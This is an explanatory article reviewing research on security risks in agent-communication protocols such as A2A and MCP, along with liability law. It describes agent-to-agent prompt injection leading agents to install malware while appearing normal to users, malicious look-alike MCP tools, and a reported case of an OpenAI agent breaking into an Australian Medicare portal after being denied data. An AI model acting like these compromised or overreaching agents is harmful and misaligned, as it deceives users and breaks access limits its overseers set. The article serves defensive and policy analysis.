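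Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but the models may have been responding to the wording and their assigned role as much as to the sender. The direct prompts surrounded the command with suspicious text, such as odd spellings and orders to ignore prior knowledge, while the second agent received only the command. It was also told in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. A fairer test would use the same message and system prompt and change only the stated sender. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

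The experiment does show that a compromised agent can damage its surroundings while seeming to the user to work normally. In the later version's aggregate results, every system whose second agent installed the malware also gave the user a correct answer to the original question. A compromised agent can also harm the user directly, for instance by passing on personal data or sending a link to a fake payment page, as in the A2A experiment.

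### Which defences would work?

Kong and colleagues propose the same set of defences against compromised agents whether the victim is another agent, a user or the environment. Most of these defences are suggestions that the survey doesn't test.

**Vetted registration** makes it harder to flood a server with fake agents. Kong and colleagues suggest strict identity checks and a limit on registrations from each internet address, though an attacker with many addresses could get around the limit. In SAGA, a system by Syros and colleagues, users register their agents with a central provider, and encrypted tokens control which agents may interact. Such checks can't rule out an agent that behaves well until others depend on it and then turns malicious. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) call this a rug pull in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*.

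**Ability tests** would require an agent to pass benchmarks before others could use it. The system would then turn the agent's identifier and description into a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, and store it somewhere such as a blockchain. A client could recompute the hash to check that the description hadn't changed.

The hash proves only that the description hasn't changed, not that it is true. Suppose a hotel agent promises to find the cheapest room but secretly favours hotels that pay it a commission. Its hash will still match. The operator could also replace the agent's model without changing the description. That leaves the benchmarks to catch the dishonesty, but they test ability, and a malicious agent may be very capable.

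**Authentication** confirms who an agent is. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that in peer-to-peer systems it doesn't stop an attacker with a genuine identity and an exaggerated description. They think it may work better with a central server, but only if the server also verifies agents' abilities. For example, the flight agent that exaggerated its abilities could have passed an identity check without changing its card.

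Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages, but it does not protect a user whose agent sends a passport number to a fraudulent hotel agent. It also cannot stop one agent from sending malicious instructions to another through an authorised channel.

**Access control** is more promising because it limits what a dishonest agent can learn or do. The hotel agent might receive the traveller's name and dates but not the rest of the calendar. Lupinacci and colleagues' results partly support this approach. The researchers tested three models with a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. When the request came from a peer, all three agents extracted the computer's address and ignored the malicious command. But the attack worked again with a file-search tool that had an option to run other programs, so giving a tool a narrow purpose is not enough if its options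 are broad.

Kong and colleagues also suggest removing instructions from agents' messages and passing on only the key facts in a structured form. This could stop a jailbreak from spreading, but a false rain warning would get through because it is a plausible claim in the right format.

**Auditing** means recording what agents send each other and looking for suspicious behaviour. PeerGuard, for example, has agents check whether each other's reasoning matches their answers. This might expose a clumsy attacker but would miss a lie supported by consistent reasoning. Logs help only after the event unless a person or program reads them in time to intervene.

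### A risk assessment of four protocols

Kong and colleagues don't say which of their 12 risks matter most. Anbiaee and colleagues rated 12 risks of their own for MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP, four each in the creation, operation and update phases. They scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A result of 1 or 2 counts as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high, so a very likely risk with moderate impact counts as high.

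The ratings are judgements based on the protocols' specifications, because there were too few public deployments to provide incident data. They are useful for comparing designs but don't predict how often attacks will happen.

- **MCP and Agora** came out worst, with high overall risk in both operation and updates. MCP doesn't require a tool to be tied to a verified provider. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and forged format documents could spread through the network.
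- **A2A** was in the middle. Its authentication limits the damage from a compromised agent, but it doesn't require proof of the claims on an Agent Card.
- **ANP** generally did best, mainly because of its verifiable identifiers, though it still had gaps in software updates and in the components that agents depend on.

ANP's result suggests that strong proof of identity doesn't require a central server. Anbiaee and colleagues also found that A2A's unlimited message queues and live updates leave it open to flooding, a danger that Kong and colleagues list under central servers.

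Both lists include impersonation, leaks and overload. Anbiaee and colleagues also list problems with updates, such as old credentials that still work and attackers who bring back versions with known flaws. Kong and colleagues' agent-to-agent list omits these problems but includes loops, bullying and manipulated rankings, which depend more on how agents behave and choose partners than on what a specification requires.

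Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of the risks they describe in an experiment on MCP. An honest server and a malicious one offered payment tools with the same name, and a client chose between them. When the client took the first tool it found, it chose the malicious one in all 100 trials if the malicious server came first and in none if it came second. When it scored the tools by their descriptions, it chose the malicious one every time if only that tool's description contained signs of trustworthiness. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it chose the malicious tool 52 times out of 100.

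These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they are weak evidence of how often real clients would make the mistake. But they show that nothing in the protocol prevented it. Anbiaee and colleagues propose using cryptographic signatures to tie each tool's identity to its provider. This would help a client that already knew which provider it wanted, but it would not have stopped the boastful flight agent, which competed under its own name.

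## What research and law does the survey call for, and what has happened since?

Kong and colleagues end the July 2025 text with seven technical directions and three legal ones. They name three more open problems on their project page but don't explain them. They set no targets for the technical items, so the last column of the table lists a suggested test where one seems possible.

| Direction | Aim | Could anyone measure progress? |
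|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Catch malicious input without slowing the agent much | Yes, by attacks caught, harmless inputs blocked and delay added |
| Message archives | Keep records that reveal tampering and survive the loss of one storage site | Yes, by trying to alter or destroy a record |
| Live supervision | Stop attacks and mistakes while they are happening | Partly, by the delay before someone intervenes |
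| Defences across protocols | Give agents and tools one identity in both A2A and MCP | Partly, because a shared identity is easy to check but "seamless" cooperation isn't |
| Responsibility | Find the step that caused a failure and each agent's share of the blame | Yes for the step, not yet for the shares |
| Message length | Adjust the length and structure of messages to the task | Yes, by success, cost and successful attacks at each length |
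| Self-organising networks | Let agents form groups for a task and then disband | No |
| Hallucination cascades (project page) | Stop false statements spreading between agents | Yes, by planting one and counting the agents that repeat it |
| Security-aware protocol design (project page) | Consider security while designing a protocol | No |
| Guarantees of semantic integrity (project page) | Prove that a message keeps its meaning | Not until someone defines meaning precisely |

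Kong and colleagues suggest using smaller detection models for filters and moving basic checks onto programmable switches and network cards, which process data as fast as it arrives. Such hardware could limit the rate of requests or match known patterns. It couldn't read encrypted messages unless they were decrypted there, and recognising a new prompt injection usually takes something closer to a language model.

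Kong et al. think that archives and live supervision will be harder to build for peer-to-peer systems than for systems with a central server. This complicates their hope for self-organising networks, which they expect to be robust and to scale well. If a group of agents disbands after each task, someone still has to keep its records.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Suppose a user wants to be in Beijing on Friday, but the first agent writes down Saturday. The other agents then correctly follow that instruction and book a flight, a hotel and museum tickets for Saturday. The bookings all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. An investigator has to trace the user's original request forward to the step where the date changed.

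*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem two months before the survey's July 2025 text. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a particular task. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them.

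Zhang and colleagues look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ′ is the run that results from correcting agent i's mistake at step t and adjusting the later steps accordingly. A mistake qualifies if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Under this definition, a harmless early slip would count as decisive if adjusting the later steps also repaired unrelated mistakes, because everything after the slip would then be right. The experts avoided this problem by judging which mistake was most serious.

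Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the source of a failure. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results across both types of system, and across tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

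| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o often found the right agent, but it was barely better than chance at finding the right step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

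The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. That would help a developer decide which agent to fix, but it wouldn't settle who was to blame for a particular accident.

The benchmark also covers only part of what Kong and colleagues want. They want a way to divide responsibility among several agents, but the benchmark assigns each failure to a single agent. It covers ordinary failures, not attacks in which a compromised agent might try to make its log look innocent. It also allows only agents to be at fault, so if a travel blog contained a false closing date, the blame would fall on the agent that relied on it.

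### Does the archive need a blockchain?

Kong and colleagues want archives for fields such as finance, where an investigator may need to reconstruct what agents told each other. They suggest using a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep jointly so that none of them can quietly rewrite it. Signed logs could do most of this more cheaply:

1. The sender signs each message, so that a later change to the text would invalidate the signature.
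2. Whoever keeps the log adds a hash of the previous entry to each new one. Changing or removing an old entry then breaks the chain.
3. The keeper stores copies in several places and regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator.

The third step makes it possible to detect whether the keeper has deleted an awkward message and recomputed all the later hashes, because the new chain would not match the hash that the outsider holds. Only entries added since the last hash was sent could still be changed undetected.

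Two companies whose agents trade with each other could simply exchange signed receipts, which would give each evidence against the other. A blockchain makes more sense when many parties must agree on the order of events, such as which agent claimed the last hotel room first, but have no record keeper they all trust. Even then, it should hold only hashes of the records. Copying passport numbers to dozens of computers would create a new risk of leaks, and the data would be hard to delete.

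Neither kind of archive shows whether a message is true.

An investigator must also be able to match records from different systems. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 helps with this. The release candidate announcement describes standard labels that let a trace follow a tool call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A trace is still weak evidence if the company that stores it can edit it, so it would also need signatures.

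### Long messages, short messages and questions

Kong and colleagues suggest that agents use long messages while they explore a task and short ones while they carry it out. A long message can explain a task in detail, so another agent is less likely to misunderstand it. But it takes more time and money to process, leaves more room to hide an attack, and may distract the model with irrelevant details. A short, structured message is cheaper to process and easier for software to check, but it may leave out something important.

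This could be risky because it leaves the most room for an attack during exploration, when an agent is most likely to be reading text from strangers. A message's structure also matters more than its length. A field that accepts only a date can't contain an instruction to the model, but a short free-text field can. The Agent Card in Kong and colleagues' A2A experiment was only a few lines long.

An agent could also send a short message and let the recipient ask about anything unclear. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order to book a flight to Springfield. An AI agent might receive the order intact and still book the wrong flight, whereas a human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Springfield, Illinois or Springfield, Massachusetts.

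Yuan and colleagues examined 18 protocols. They found that most have increasingly good support for delivering messages and defining their format, but little for clarifying a request, establishing shared context or checking that an action matches what the sender meant. Developers therefore put these functions into prompts or their own software. As a result, two agents from different companies may follow the same protocol and still misunderstand each other, and each new partner may require more custom code.

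A2A and MCP offer limited support for clarifying a request. An A2A task can pause for more input, and an MCP server can ask the user a question during a tool call. Under the July 2026 revision, the server can return a question such as whether to delete three files, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. However, the server has to recognise that it needs to ask. In the Springfield example, the protocol could carry the question, but nothing in it would prompt an agent to ask if the agent had already assumed the user meant Illinois.

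Clarification also does little against deliberate attacks, since a malicious hotel agent can answer questions with more lies.

### One identity across protocols

Kong and colleagues complain that agents and tools have no universal identity across A2A and MCP. They want an identity system as widely shared as IPv4, the addressing system that much of the internet uses. MCP has since improved its authorisation, but this doesn't provide a shared identity.

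The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes six changes to authorisation. Its maintainers say the changes bring it closer to common uses of OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. In OAuth, the user logs in through an authorisation server, which gives the program a code to exchange for access.

One of the changes protects against a mix-up attack. An MCP client may use many authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. If the attacker confuses the client about which server it is using, the client may send a code from a legitimate server to the malicious one. Clients must now check the issuer's name in each reply. Some servers don't yet include this name, and clients won't be expected to reject their replies until a future version.

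Clients must also tie their credentials to the server that issued them. The other four changes mostly clarify the rules or remove practical obstacles, such as servers rejecting desktop programs that they misclassify as websites. The final revision went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorisation in MCP can involve several systems and organisations. Authorisation becomes harder when an A2A request leads to an MCP call. For example, a traveller's agent might ask a hotel agent for a room, and the hotel agent might then use a payment tool. The MCP changes can help the hotel agent get access to the tool safely, but they don't show whether the traveller agreed to the payment.

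A2A and MCP are now both under the Linux Foundation. Google gave it A2A in June 2025, and it includes the Agentic AI Foundation, which houses MCP. A2A has since reached version 1.0, which Ghumare's guide covers. MCP's rules for making changes have become more formal. Its November 2025 revision established a governance structure and formal working groups, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Since July 2026, a change to the standard can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching test, which should make it easier to find software that ignores a new security rule.

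### Who is liable?

On the law, Kong and colleagues first ask for clearer rules on who pays when an agent injures someone or damages property. They say the law doesn't clearly divide responsibility among developers, users and businesses, and give the example of an accident involving several self-driving cars travelling in formation.

Some relevant law already existed in 2025. The European Union had updated its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to treat software as a product. But a forum post, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, argues that most claimants will be unable to prove that the software caused their loss.

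In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed a CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

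The SAFE AI Act's clause is fairly clear when one company's agent harms a stranger by mistake. It is less clear when an attacker hijacks the agent, since the attacker would have intended the harm even though the developer did not. Making developers liable also doesn't settle how several of them should share the cost of a crash between cars that run different models.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, deals with shared responsibility more directly. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which generally means the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. Each party's share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

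This would let victims receive money without first tracing fault through a long chain of agents. The companies would still have to trace it to settle their shares, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this could be difficult. Courts can use human experts, but the three experts in their study needed many hours to label failures that nobody was trying to conceal.

### What would count as copying an agent?

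Second, Kong and colleagues call for better protection of intellectual property. They note that some publishers of open models restrict the use of their models, for instance by requiring developers to publish agents built on them. They say there is no clear standard for plagiarism in agents, and ask whether the threshold should be 50 or 90 per cent.

It isn't clear what the percentage would measure. Two agents may use the same openly available model but have different instructions, tools and memories, while agents whose developers shared no code may behave almost identically. A court could more easily decide whether someone copied specific code or broke a specific licence. This request is also the least related to agent communication, and a threshold would do little to make that communication safer.

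### Whose law applied to the Medicare breach?

The third request concerns agents that cross borders. Kong and colleagues give the example of someone using an agent trained in another country to commit a crime. They say it would be hard to determine which country's law applies, and that there are no unified standards for supervision or mechanisms for judicial cooperation.

A breach in Australia raised a related problem, although nobody had told the agent to commit a crime. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it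 had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

Both sides responded slowly. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it the next day. The case supports Kong and colleagues' call for live supervision, since the review found the breach only after the agent had taken the data.

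Choosing which country's law applies is of limited use if that law does not cover what the agent did. In the OpenAI breach, the victim's location and the company responsible for the agent were both clear, but it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

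Australia now plans a regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors might then not need to prove that anyone ordered a breach, but they would have to show which precautions were reasonable.

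These plans give Australia power over companies that want access to its market. They would do less against an anonymous operator abroad who runs a freely downloadable model, which is closer to the case Kong and colleagues describe. Finding that person and obtaining evidence would still require help from other countries. The EU's AI Act allows European regulators to share information about incidents with their American counterparts, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that limits on the duty to report could leave some incidents undisclosed to regulators.
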